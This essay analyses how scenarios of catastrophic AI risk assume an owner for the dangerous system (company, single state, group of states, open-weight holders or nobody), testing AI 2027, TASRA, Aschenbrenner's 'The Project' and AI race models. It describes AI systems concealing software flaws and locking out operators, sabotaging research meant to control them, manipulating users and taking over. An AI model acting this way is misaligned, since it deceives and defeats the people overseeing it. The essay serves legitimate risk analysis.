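# Who Owns the AI in Catastrophic-Risk Scenarios: Company, State or No One

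## What it means to own an AI system, and how to find the owner a scenario assumes

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) usually reason from scenarios, which are accounts of how an AI system could kill very large numbers of people or leave a society permanently in the hands of a few. Each scenario assumes an owner for the dangerous system, often a private company and sometimes a government, or assumes that nobody can control it. Ownership determines who has a reason to take the risk, who gains if it turns out well, and who could give the order to stop. Scenarios do not always specify the owner or how much the outcome depends on who it is.

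An invented case shows the difference. A company trains a model that finds and repairs flaws in software far faster than people can. The company's engineers notice that the model conceals some of the flaws it finds. A rival is about to launch a similar product and investors want revenue, so the directors release the model on schedule. Within a year it is running in banks, hospitals and power grids. It then uses the concealed flaws to lock out the people who operate those systems.

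If a defence ministry owned the same model and nothing else changed, the engineers would notice the same concealment. But the ministry has no investors or customers, and nothing in the story explains why it would hurry the model into hospitals and banks. It would more likely keep the model secret. A writer could give the ministry a reason to hurry, such as a rival state whose own model is nearly ready, but then the model would spread through military networks, and different people would be in a position to stop it.

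A threat model is this sort of step-by-step account of who or what acts, by what means, and why nothing stops it. In both versions of the story above, the cause is misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. Other threat models involve misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do serious harm, or power concentration, where a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over a society, either gradually or by a coup. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) draws similar distinctions based on who or what is primarily responsible for the harm. It classes power concentration as a systemic risk, one that emerges without any single actor intending it. That description fits a deliberate seizure of power badly, though the term "power concentration" has to cover that case too.

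### Title, income, control and custody

To "own" an AI system can mean to have title, a right to the income, control or custody, and a different party can hold each. Title covers the company, its computers and its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Title and the right to the income are both forms of legal ownership. Control is the practical power to decide how the system is trained, used, restricted or shut down, whoever holds title. Custody is physical possession of the weights and the computers that run them.

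Scholars of corporations have long known that one person can hold title to a company while another controls it. Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, gave the example of a child who owns a business while a guardian holds the power over it. Means then tried to establish who could choose the board of directors at each of the 200 largest American corporations outside finance at the end of 1929. The existing management could do so in 44 per cent of the companies, which held 58 per cent of the group's wealth. People who owned half the stock or more controlled only 11 per cent of the companies and 6 per cent of the wealth. Means admitted that many of the entries were careful guesses, but the gap is too wide for guesswork to explain.

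The largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad held about a third of one per cent of its stock. A holder that small can skip the vote or sign it over to a committee that the managers pick. The committee elects the directors, so the managers in effect choose their own successors. Shareholders do sometimes revolt. In 1929 Rockefeller, who held 14.5 per cent of the stock in one company, won a public fight to remove Colonel Stewart, who ran it. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, Berle and Means (1932) concluded that an investor surrenders wealth to those in control and may become "merely recipient of the wages of capital". A scenario in which shareholders' greed leads a company to release a dangerous model therefore also needs a way for the shareholders to get the managers to do what they want.

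Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The costs and benefits of ownership*, separate specific rights, which a contract spells out, from residual rights, which cover whatever the contract leaves open. Because listing every right is costly, it can make sense for one party to buy all the residual rights. They define ownership as this purchase. The other party loses those rights, so in their theory one firm buys another when control raises the productivity of the buyer's management by more than losing control lowers the productivity of the seller's.

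Contracts for AI systems leave many uses uncovered, because nobody knows what next year's model will be able to do. Suppose a company licenses a model to an army for translation and supply planning, and an updated version turns out to be good at picking targets, which the contract doesn't mention. In Grossman and Hart's sense, the owner is whoever gets to decide about that use, even if someone else holds legal title. The distinction between control and title is also central to the 2026 debates over nationalising AI companies, since a government can take control without taking title.

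Other writers have begun to apply the idea to AI. *Delegation Rights* (2026) treats the power to let an AI agent act inside a user's existing account as a residual right, and compares how investment changes when the platform holds it, when the user holds it, and under a system of certified delegation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers personal data, where consent given today cannot list uses that nobody has thought of yet. A company that holds the residual right will exploit those uses. If the people described by the data hold it, they have to approve each new use, and they tire of doing so. A trustee may drift away from their interests or fall under someone else's influence. Each of these holders has flaws, and there is no obvious reason to expect a faultless one for powerful AI models.

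Custody of an AI system needs to be considered separately from legal rights over it. The economics paper *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* points out that theories like Grossman and Hart's implicitly assume perfect enforcement of residual rights. This assumption matters little for a steel mill, which is hard to steal. But model weights are files, and a thief who copies them can run and retrain the copy while the company keeps every legal right.

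### Five kinds of owner

Control is the best of the four for sorting scenarios, because whoever has it decides whether to train, release or switch off a dangerous system. Sorting by control gives five types of owner.

| Owner type | Title and income | Control | Custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | The company, and through it the shareholders | Directors and executives, within the law | The company and its data-centre suppliers |
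| Single state | The state, or a company working under its orders | Ministers, officials or commanders | State facilities or a contractor's |
| Group of states | A joint body or its members | Whoever the members' voting rules empower | One or more member countries |
| Many holders of open weights | Often still the original developer, under a licence | Each holder, over that holder's own copy | Everyone who has downloaded the weights |
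| No effective human owner | Perhaps a company or state on paper | No person or institution | Machines that no responsible person can reach or knows about |

Open weights are model weights that anyone can download. Each holder can switch off their own copy, though nobody can switch off all of them. Open weights therefore belong in a different row from AI without an effective owner, the last row, where nobody can switch off even one copy.

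Real cases will fit more than one row. A company that takes government orders on military uses but sets its own prices is a state-controlled owner for military decisions and a private owner for pricing. Means had the same difficulty with corporations, and wrote that some managements would be puzzled to say who controlled their own. A practical solution is to ask who controls the particular decision that the scenario depends on.

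### Owner substitution

The ministry story above is an example of owner substitution, a test that can be set out as a procedure:

1. Write the scenario as a list of steps, with the reason why each follows. Include the reason why nobody stops it.
2. Beside each step, note what it requires of the owner: a motive, a legal power, custody of the weights, or the absence of anyone above the owner.
3. Replace the owner. Keep the technology, the date and the rest of the world as they were.
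4. Find the first step that no longer follows.
5. Try to repair it with a motive or power that the new owner would plausibly have. If the repair brings in new facts, the scenario depended on its owner.

The last step is needed because a critic who only points out that a ministry has no shareholders has shown very little. Governments also hurry, cut corners and hide failures.

The "production web" in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) is a well-known story and a good test case. Competing companies adopt software that does their managers' work, and those that keep humans in charge fall behind and close. The fully automated companies trade more and more with each other, until together they can mine, build, ship and manufacture with no human input. They go on to use up farmland, water and air that people need. Critch and Russell reduce the story to four steps: AI spreads while it is useful, competition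 makes institutions hand over control, people cannot agree on when to slow down, and the closed loop of companies has no incentive to protect anyone.

If a single state controlled all those firms, two of the steps would no longer hold. Slow firms wouldn't have to close, because the state could keep them open, and slowing down would take one government's decision instead of everyone's agreement. But if a dozen rival states each had their own automated economy, the pressure to hand over control would return, and so would the failure to agree. The story requires competing owners, but they don't have to be private, although Critch and Russell tell it with companies throughout.

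Another of their stories depends partly on the owner being a company. "X-corp" uses automated experiments to win users, and the software learns to make users cause each other problems that only X-corp's tools can solve. Employees object, but the strategy is making a lot of money and the time for changing it never seems right. An outside audit finds nothing because nobody can interpret the system. A public agency would not have the same financial reason to keep the strategy unless somebody rewarded it for its number of users. An audit would still find nothing, because a ministry's auditors couldn't interpret the system either.

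Owner substitution can lead to one of three findings. The scenario may depend on a stated assumption about who owns the AI, as in the X-corp case, where the text is explicit that profit keeps the harmful strategy going. It may depend on an assumption that is left unstated. Or it may not depend on any particular owner, in which case any owner named is incidental.

Unstated premises are common in arguments about AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to break down 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. Speakers left at least one premise unstated for 76 per cent of the conclusions. They nearly always stated their forecasts (95 per cent) but left about a third of their causal claims implicit. A scenario's assumptions about an owner's motives are usually causal claims. The figures come from one podcast,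 where people speak more loosely than they write, and the missing premises are reconstructions that assume the speaker meant to be coherent. Two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers.

Two of the arguments in that study show the difference between an assumption that is needed and one that is not. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, argues that breakthroughs spread quickly through the technology industry, so no single actor gets a lasting lead. If the owner were a government that classified its research, the breakthroughs would not spread. LeCun's premise therefore assumes, without saying so, that owners publish their research or at least leak it. He has other arguments for the same conclusion, so changing the owner weakens his case but does not refute it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the pessimistic end of the debate,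 argues that guaranteed permanent control of a superintelligent system would require software that runs without bugs for a hundred years or more, which nobody has ever produced. His argument is equally strong whether the system belongs to a company, an army or a treaty organisation.

### What existing classifications sort by

The best-known catalogues of AI risk don't sort risks by owner. *TASRA* derives its six types by asking in turn whether a unified group is primarily accountable for the technology, and whether its creators expected a major effect on society, expected a substantial risk, and intended harm. Critch and Russell ask whether the creators act for a state only if they intended harm, so a ministry that causes a disaster by mistake falls in the same category as a company that does so. They say that a complete taxonomy can be useless, such as one that sorts harms by whether the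 day of the month is a prime number, and that a good one reveals new risks or suggests remedies. Theirs was not meant to address ownership, but it did reveal harms for which nobody in particular is responsible, at a time when most papers on extinction risk dealt with a single misaligned system.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is the largest catalogue, with 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks in its March 2026 version. It sorts them under two schemes. The first covers cause and timing. The earlier frameworks attribute 42 per cent of the risks to AI systems and 38 per cent to humans, present 35 per cent as intentional and 35 per cent as unintentional, and place 62 per cent after deployment and 13 per cent before it. The "human" category does not distinguish between a chief executive, a general and a lone criminal. The second scheme sorts risks by type of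 harm into 24 subdomains, and two of the definitions refer to owners. Power centralisation favours those with "access to or ownership of powerful AI systems", and competitive dynamics involve "AI developers or state-like actors". Both phrases group cases that owner substitution would separate.

From September to November 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about those 24 subdomains for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used a Delphi study, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which participants see each other's ratings and reasons and can revise their own. For each risk in their own field, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm. The highest level meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If companies and governments carry on as they are, the experts on average put the chance of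 a catastrophe within five years at 21.5 per cent from dangerous AI capabilities, 21 per cent from weapons and cyberattacks, 18 per cent from power centralisation and 16.6 per cent from competitive dynamics.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these are the opinions of risk specialists, who tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do. They also acknowledge that "weapons and cyberattacks" covers everything from national autonomous-weapons programmes to individuals with off-the-shelf tools. Because the 21 per cent average spans that whole range, a reader cannot tell from it whether the experts fear states or individuals.

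For nearly every risk, the experts also rated developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors", such as governments and regulators, as the two groups bearing the most responsibility. A government that trained its own general-purpose model would belong to both. Saeri and colleagues worry that the two groups could weaken together, with developers lobbying for softer rules, but this requires the developer and the government to be separate. The experts then estimated the risks again, assuming that organisations and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The estimate fell to 7 per cent for competitive dynamics and 11 per cent for power centralisation. Both estimates depend on a government that is willing to restrain the developers. If the government itself is racing or gathering power, somebody else would have to make the effort, and the survey did not cover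 who that would be.

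## Scenarios that assume a private company

In scenarios where a private company owns the dangerous AI, a government usually watches or regulates, but the company makes the decisions. Even a company no greedier than other businesses has reasons to take risks. A catastrophe would mostly harm people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders, the first developer to succeed gets the largest rewards, and a rival can overtake the company while it spends time on safety.

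### Why rival firms might take too much risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) treats harm to outsiders as a market failure. A market fails in this sense when a company doesn't bear all the harm and expense of developing its product. The report's example is an AI system that produces intimate images of people without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that never appears in the company's accounts. Companies have least reason to invest in prevention when the harm is spread across many people, arrives late or is hard to trace. Catastrophes are an extreme case, since no company could pay compensation for a million deaths and its shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth.

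Victims can sue, but Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing liability law is adequate. It is hard to link a harm to a particular design choice, and developers, application builders and users share the responsibility. A company that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful one. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted safety measures, but there is little evidence so far about how well these work over the long term. These points describe companies' incentives but don't establish how far companies follow them.

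*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each choose between deploying an AI system now and testing it privately first. An unsafe system can cause a catastrophe, and the firm pays for only part of the harm. A firm that deploys first gets a larger share of the market, so both may deploy early even though they would earn more in total by waiting. This is more likely when their technologies are similar, because a head start is worth most against a rival whose system also turns out to be safe.

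A firm with only partial liability can still have the right incentive about when to deploy. A monopolist does if it keeps a tenth of the benefits as profit and pays for a tenth of the harm. Competition can also make firms deploy too late, because each waits for the other to try its system on the public. But Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw a system once it proves unsafe, with no further harm, so their analysis doesn't cover an AI system that nobody can switch off.

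In these scenarios, the company's head start comes from user data, the cost to customers of switching supplier, and AI that helps build its successor. A government laboratory without customers would have only the last, which may be enough if AI does most of the research.

### When firms race towards an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction of those resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

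Above a critical number of firms, AGI has a negative expected value for the firms themselves, but they still race to build it. Dziuda explained the reason to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some company leaders warn about extinction while investing billions in AGI, and why some of them ask for regulation, since a rule that slows everyone removes the pressure to keep up.

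The following illustration is the writer's own, with invented numbers and rules. Each firm has one unit of resources and buys lottery tickets with whatever it spends on speed. One extra ticket stands for nobody reaching AGI. If a firm wins, the chance of doom is half the share of its resources that it spent on speed. A winner that avoids doom gains 100, and doom costs every firm 100, including any that stayed out. If a firm spends *x* on speed and *y* stands for each firm's spending in turn, including its own, its expected payoff is:

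100 × [*x*(1 − *x*/2) − the sum of all *y*²/2] ÷ (1 + the sum of all *y*)

Each firm chooses the *x* that is best for itself, given what the others do. The results for identical firms are:

| Number of firms | Share spent on speed | Risk of doom if AGI arrives | Expected value of AGI to each firm | Risk of doom if every firm has four times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 21% | +59 | 15% |
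| 2 | 46% | 23% | +15 | 22% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| 6 | 56% | 28% | −16 | 29% |

With six firms, each has a 12 per cent chance of winning safely and a 28 per cent chance of doom, so AGI is worth −16 to it. A firm that dropped out would still face the 28 per cent risk from the other five but could no longer win, so AGI would be worth −28 to it, and it therefore stays in. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among firms has a larger effect on risk than the table shows. One firm with six units produces a 14 per cent risk, while six firms with one unit each produce a 28 per cent risk.

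The last column shows a result that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also obtain. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the risk of doom below the critical number and raise it above. Below that number, AGI is worth having, and firms hurry partly because they fear nobody will reach it. Richer firms fear this less and can spend more on safety. Above the critical number, firms would be better off if nobody reached AGI, and holding back makes that slightly more likely. But when their rivals are rich, AGI will probably arrive anyway, so firms have less reason to hold back.

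A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The critical number of firms for the real industry is unknown. In the illustration, it equals two plus the prize divided by the loss, so it would rise from three to four if each firm's loss from doom were half the prize instead of equal to it.

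Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can improve the outcome in some circumstances. It offers a safer route to AGI, and UChicago Harris adds that it can encourage private firms to be more careful. If a public project with one unit of resources joins the six firms in the illustration and spends a fifth of it on speed, the risk falls from 28 to 27 per cent, almost entirely because the safer project might win. If the public project behaved like a seventh firm, the risk would rise to 29 per cent. The benefit therefore depends on the project's caution, which the model assumes but which a government that badly wanted to win might not exercise.

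The race could still happen if the companies were replaced by other owners, because it requires separate decision-makers, a prize for the first and a disaster that all of them share. An older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, summarised in *A model of AI development*, has "teams" with no stated owner, and there too extra teams can increase the danger. RAND has modelled the same kind of race between countries. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is about firms, but its "suicide region", where competitors deploy as fast as they can despite an expected loss, also arises from rivalry and a shared disaster.

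A different owner could still weigh doom differently. The firms in the illustration ignore everyone else's losses. Suppose six governments raced instead, and each included its citizens' deaths and so counted doom as a loss of 1,000. AGI would still have a negative expected value and the governments would still race, but they would spend only about 10 per cent of their resources on speed, and the risk would fall to 5 per cent. Rivalry is enough to start the race, but ignoring other people's losses makes it much more dangerous. Real governments may count those losses less carefully.

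### Customers who pay for safety

Some of a model's mistakes hurt the businesses that buy it, so those businesses have a reason to pay for a model that makes fewer of them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI company that supplies several competing businesses. In its example, travel agencies use a chatbot that may give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency whose chatbot does this loses its reputation. The AI company loses nothing directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

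The AI company first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each business over a fee. The businesses can add their own safety training before they compete for consumers. More training data reduces accidents, with diminishing returns. A business's cost per unit of output is *a* + *b*/*N*^*β*, where *N* is the effective amount of safety data, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how costly accidents are, and *β* measures how quickly training reduces them.

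Competition generally makes the businesses spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, since each wants lower costs than its rivals. The AI company may spend too little, because its fees capture only part of what safety is worth to its customers. The customers would be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but each bargains separately. The AI company spends more when it has more customers, because one round of training improves the model for all of them.

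Competition reduces safety in the race model, but Tsoy describes a different situation, in which the competitors are the AI's buyers and the harm is the ordinary kind that a buyer notices. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and assumes that access to the AI model doesn't allow one business to drive the others out of the market. A race to AGI violates both conditions.

Both patterns could be true of the same company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, because reliability is part of a product's quality, but that they neglect research on rare catastrophes. The evidence for neglect includes a growing number of reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. These reports don't show how common the practice is, and there is at least one prominent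 case of restraint. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of unknown software flaws, and withheld it from public release.

Most of Tsoy's results no longer hold if the AI company has no customers. The formula for its extra safety spending is multiplied by the number of customers, so the spending falls to zero, although Tsoy assumes at least two customers and this takes the formula beyond its intended range. There is also no fee to raise and no competition between buyers to push safety up. The owner's only remaining incentive comes from using the model and bearing the losses from its accidents. An army would still want to remove errors that killed its own soldiers, but it would have less reason to spend money on preventing harm to other people. A minimum safety standard could still work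 if someone could enforce it on the owner.

Like a state laboratory, a company can own an AI that has no customers. CNAS, a Washington think tank, distinguishes selling AI to businesses, consumers or governments from using it internally. Businesses and governments tend to be cautious buyers. Consumers often know too little to judge the risk, and some of the risk falls on other people. Internal use involves no outside buyer, and governments find its risks hard to manage. If a company keeps its most capable model for its own research, commercial pressure for safety is weakest on the model that could do the most damage.

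### A company at the centre and a government drawn in late

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenBrain, a fictional American company that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026, OpenBrain is making algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster with the help of its Agent-1 model. The company cites the danger of such capabilities as a reason not to inform the public, whose understanding of what AI can do falls further behind.

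Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, retells the rest of the plot in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). In early 2027 China steals the leading model's weights, which makes the race closer. AI then improves itself from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. OpenBrain's staff see signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control. The company carries on, and someone resigns and leaks a memo about the warning signs to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending it votes to race, and by 2030 a misaligned AI that already runs almost everything kills nearly all humans with a biological weapon. In the other, a delay of a few months and a safer way of building AI are just enough to avoid this.

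The table replaces OpenBrain with a laboratory run by the US government and leaves its rivals as they were.

| Step in the scenario | What it requires | With a government laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain spends $100 billion on data centres | Investors or another source of money | Follows if the government pays |
| It releases Agent-1 after rivals' public models match its previous one | Customers and commercial rivals | No longer follows |
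| It mostly stops its security team from adopting measures that could slow research | Any race | Can follow, though a state may put secrecy first |
| It uses its best AI to build better AI | An owner who wants faster progress | Follows |
| It involves the government to protect their relationship | A separate government with power over the owner | No longer follows |
| Someone resigns and a memo reaches the press | Staff willing to leak | Less likely if the memo is classified |
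| Company and government representatives vote together | Shared control | Officials would decide alone |
| The committee votes to keep racing because China is only months behind | A close rival | Follows |
| The misaligned AI takes over | Humans who hand it most decisions | Follows |

If a government laboratory replaced OpenBrain, the release of Agent-1 would be the first step to fail, but the catastrophe doesn't depend on that release. The laboratory could keep Agent-1 secret and still use it to build its successors. The ending therefore requires misaligned AI and a close race, but not profit. Investors and revenue help explain how OpenBrain became so powerful, but a large enough public budget could make a government laboratory as powerful.

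Kokotajlo and colleagues also include a state-directed project in their scenario. In mid-2026 China's leader begins to nationalise the country's AI research, and the best researchers eventually join a collective under a company called DeepCent. China's AI is misaligned in both endings. In the better ending, the American AI is probably safe because its developers slowed down and changed their methods, not because a private company owns it.

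Private ownership matters more to who could have stopped the project. Because OpenBrain is separate from the government, officials learn about the danger late, and two institutions have to agree at the decisive moment. If a government laboratory ran the project, officials would probably know sooner, but the project would lose an outside check.

Lifland and his co-authors have since revised several of the scenario's assumptions. He told AXRP that they chose one dominant company because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when they started writing in early 2024. The gap had narrowed by the time they published, but changing that assumption would have meant rewriting the whole story. Lifland now expects a close race, and thinks they could have foreseen one if they had guessed that computing power would be spread over several companies.

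A closer race would probably shorten the gap between what companies use internally and what they release, so outsiders would know more. But the companies would also distrust one another, and each would be racing its domestic rivals as well as China. Lifland thinks several centres of power would make it somewhat harder for one group to take control, unless the government favoured one company, which could then overpower the others even if their models were nearly as good.

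Steven Veld explores such a race in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). OpenBrain now has two competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it as 2027 begins.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder has arrived when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. At 75 per cent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. They now forecast what would happen if only technical limits slowed AI down, so their dates don't allow for government intervention.

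They think the scenario's account of China in mid-2026 was less accurate. As far as they know, the Chinese government has not merged the country's AI projects or heavily prioritized acquiring computing power. This removes the scenario's main example of a state taking over AI development, although the race in the scenario doesn't depend on such a takeover. They put the leading Chinese models about four months behind on a combined measure of capabilities, and think this may understate the gap.

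*AI 2040: Plan A*, described by Rodriguez and Cox, presents the same team's preferred remedy and requires governments to act much earlier than they do in the 2025 story. In it, the United States and China make a verified agreement to ban runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. Such an agreement would remove the pressure behind the committee's vote to race, whether the American project was public or private.

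Private ownership matters more to the scenario when there are several leading companies instead of one. In the original version, OpenBrain was already several months ahead of its domestic rivals, so if the US government had taken it over, the race with China would still have continued. In Veld's version, the two domestic rivals are only a month behind, so the government could end the race between the three companies by taking them all over. It would still have to decide how fast to go in the race with China.

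## Scenarios that assume a government project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted something close to a government takeover of the leading AI companies. In "The Project," part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he expects "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, whether or not people like the idea.

### The Project

Aschenbrenner expects a frightening demonstration of AI, perhaps a model that hacks critical systems by itself, to persuade officials that AGI is a military technology. The discovery of Chinese spies in the leading companies may add to their alarm. In his scenario, officials start to ask in 2026 or 2027 whether the United States needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. The companies then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress pays trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. He expects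 the government to be late and clumsy, as it was with the atomic bomb. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, but Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort didn't start until December 1941.

The Project need not involve literal nationalisation. The Defense Department might work with the AI companies as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture. The companies would still own the AI, but the state would control it and it would be kept at guarded sites. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its work on bombers to build the 707 airliner.

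Aschenbrenner's most concrete reason for a government project is the risk of theft. He thinks that without government vetting, monitoring and physical security, no private company can protect its weights from a determined Chinese effort to steal them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year's work on how such a project could be run, takes a similar view. It says China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories, but warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

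The risk of theft shows only that companies need the state's help to guard the weights. Intelligence agencies could do that while a company went on deciding what to train, so the case for state control has to come from Aschenbrenner's other arguments. He fears that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government, and he trusts a company's board less than the courts, laws and military traditions that have restrained the American state for centuries. He also expects rival companies to hurry through the most dangerous months too fast for regulation, whereas a single project could give up part of its lead to work on safety.

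Aschenbrenner also wants The Project to beat China, so the officials in charge would have their own reason to hurry. He admits he isn't confident a government would handle the danger competently.

Aschenbrenner presents The Project mainly as a forecast, so it can be compared with events. Later in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. This is not independent confirmation, because Aschenbrenner had helped to popularise the idea. The software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model found in April 2026 arguably count as the frightening demonstration in his forecast, but Anthropic itself decided to withhold the model. As of early December 2026, the leading American models still come from separate companies, and there is no publicly known national project.

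The forecast has until the end of 2028 to come true, and its technical part still looks plausible. Aschenbrenner expected AI agents to start automating software engineering widely by 2027 or 2028, and the AI Futures Project's 2026 forecasts for an automated coder fall in the same period.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A project meant to beat China would give China a reason to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) turn that reason into a theory of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang is a founder of the data company Scale AI. They call the theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. It has five steps:

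1. A state begins a project that could let it dominate its rivals.
2. The rivals learn about the project through spying.
3. They expect to lose either way. If the project succeeds, they are at the other state's mercy, and if it fails, nobody may be able to control the AI.
4. They threaten to disable it, by covert tampering, cyberattacks on its data centres or, in the end, physical attack.
5. The state believes the threat and holds back.

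The theory is about "any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". For it to work, rivals must be able to recognise such a bid, and the party they threaten must be able to halt the work. A government project can meet both conditions, but a private industry may meet neither.

Suppose four American companies are each preparing a training run that might produce superintelligence, and none of them takes orders from the government. China warns Washington that it will attack unless the runs stop. Washington cannot legally stop them without a new law or an emergency order. Each company could stop its own run but would fall behind any that continued. If China disabled only one data centre, the other three companies would benefit. China would also struggle to tell a bid for dominance from a run meant for next year's commercial product, since both use the same chips.

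Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that a cyberattack works just as well on a private data centre, and they already expect spies to target companies. Their options for escalation include threats to things other than AI that a government values, which would give Washington a strong reason to restrain its companies. Inspections or a jointly held off switch could also cover private data centres. This reply saves much of the theory, but deterrence still requires the state to control the AI before the threat arrives, even if it doesn't own it. If a government started looking for the legal power to intervene only after China's warning, the training run might finish first.

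Mazarr, who works at RAND, doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is credible, because an attacker would face hundreds of possible targets, its intelligence about them would be unreliable, and there is no clear point at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack. Mazarr prefers mutual restraint and better defences. Several private developers would add to the attacker's difficulties, because it would have more sites to watch and more projects to judge.

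### Four futures and their owners

Both The Project and the threat of sabotage appear in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI. The team describes four scenarios for how the world might respond to advanced AI and rates the risks of each. The table adds the assumed owner of the AI in each scenario.

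| Future | Owner of the AI | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Unstated; governments together control whether anyone may train dangerous models | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The US government | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Private companies, and anyone who downloads an open model | High | High | Medium | Medium |
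| Threat of Sabotage | Unstated; any project that other countries can see and attack | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

In Off Switch and Halt, countries first build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development, such as controls on specialised chips. They then halt it, possibly for decades, until researchers can show that it is safe to continue. Companies could still own their models and computers throughout, but they would lose the right to decide what to train.

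The US National Project takes Aschenbrenner's idea further. The government races to build advanced AI and then establishes "unilateral control over global AI development". To succeed, it must stay ahead of other countries, avoid war with them, keep the AI aligned and prevent anyone inside the government from seizing power. The MIRI team thinks some of these tasks are so difficult that attempting the project would be unacceptably dangerous.

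Light-Touch is close to the present arrangement, in which governments do little to restrict private companies. The team doubts that this can last, because it expects governments to step in as AI becomes important to their armies and economies. Threat of Sabotage resembles the theory of Hendrycks and colleagues. It requires an awkward balance in which projects are secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing the AI, yet open enough for foreign governments to follow their progress and disrupt it. Training now takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide, but that could change.

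Comparing Light-Touch with the US National Project comes close to changing only who owns the AI. When the government replaces the companies, the risk of losing control stays high, the risk of misuse falls, and the risks of war and a lasting bad regime rise. These judgements come from a team that favours a halt. The two scenarios also differ in aim, since the government project sets out to control AI development everywhere. A government laboratory that only wanted to keep up with China would be less provocative than this project, while a private company that sought world dominance with Washington's support might be just as provocative. The higher risk of war therefore comes at least partly from the project's aim.

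The lower risk of misuse has more to do with the number of owners than with whether the owner is a government. If there is only one project and it keeps its weights secret, terrorists have no model to download. A careful company could also keep its weights secret, but the danger would remain if a competitor released an equally capable model.

### Two states and a shared disaster

Some economic models of AI races have countries as the competitors instead of companies. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan models two competitors that each choose when to deploy AGI. In the May 2026 draft, Tan calls them "sovereign agents" and has the United States and China in mind, though some passages still refer to firms.

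*V* is the value of AGI, *I* is the cost of deploying it, *π* is the probability that it is safe, and *D* is the loss that each side suffers if it isn't. *S* is the share of the value that goes to the side that doesn't deploy first. The two sides' expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

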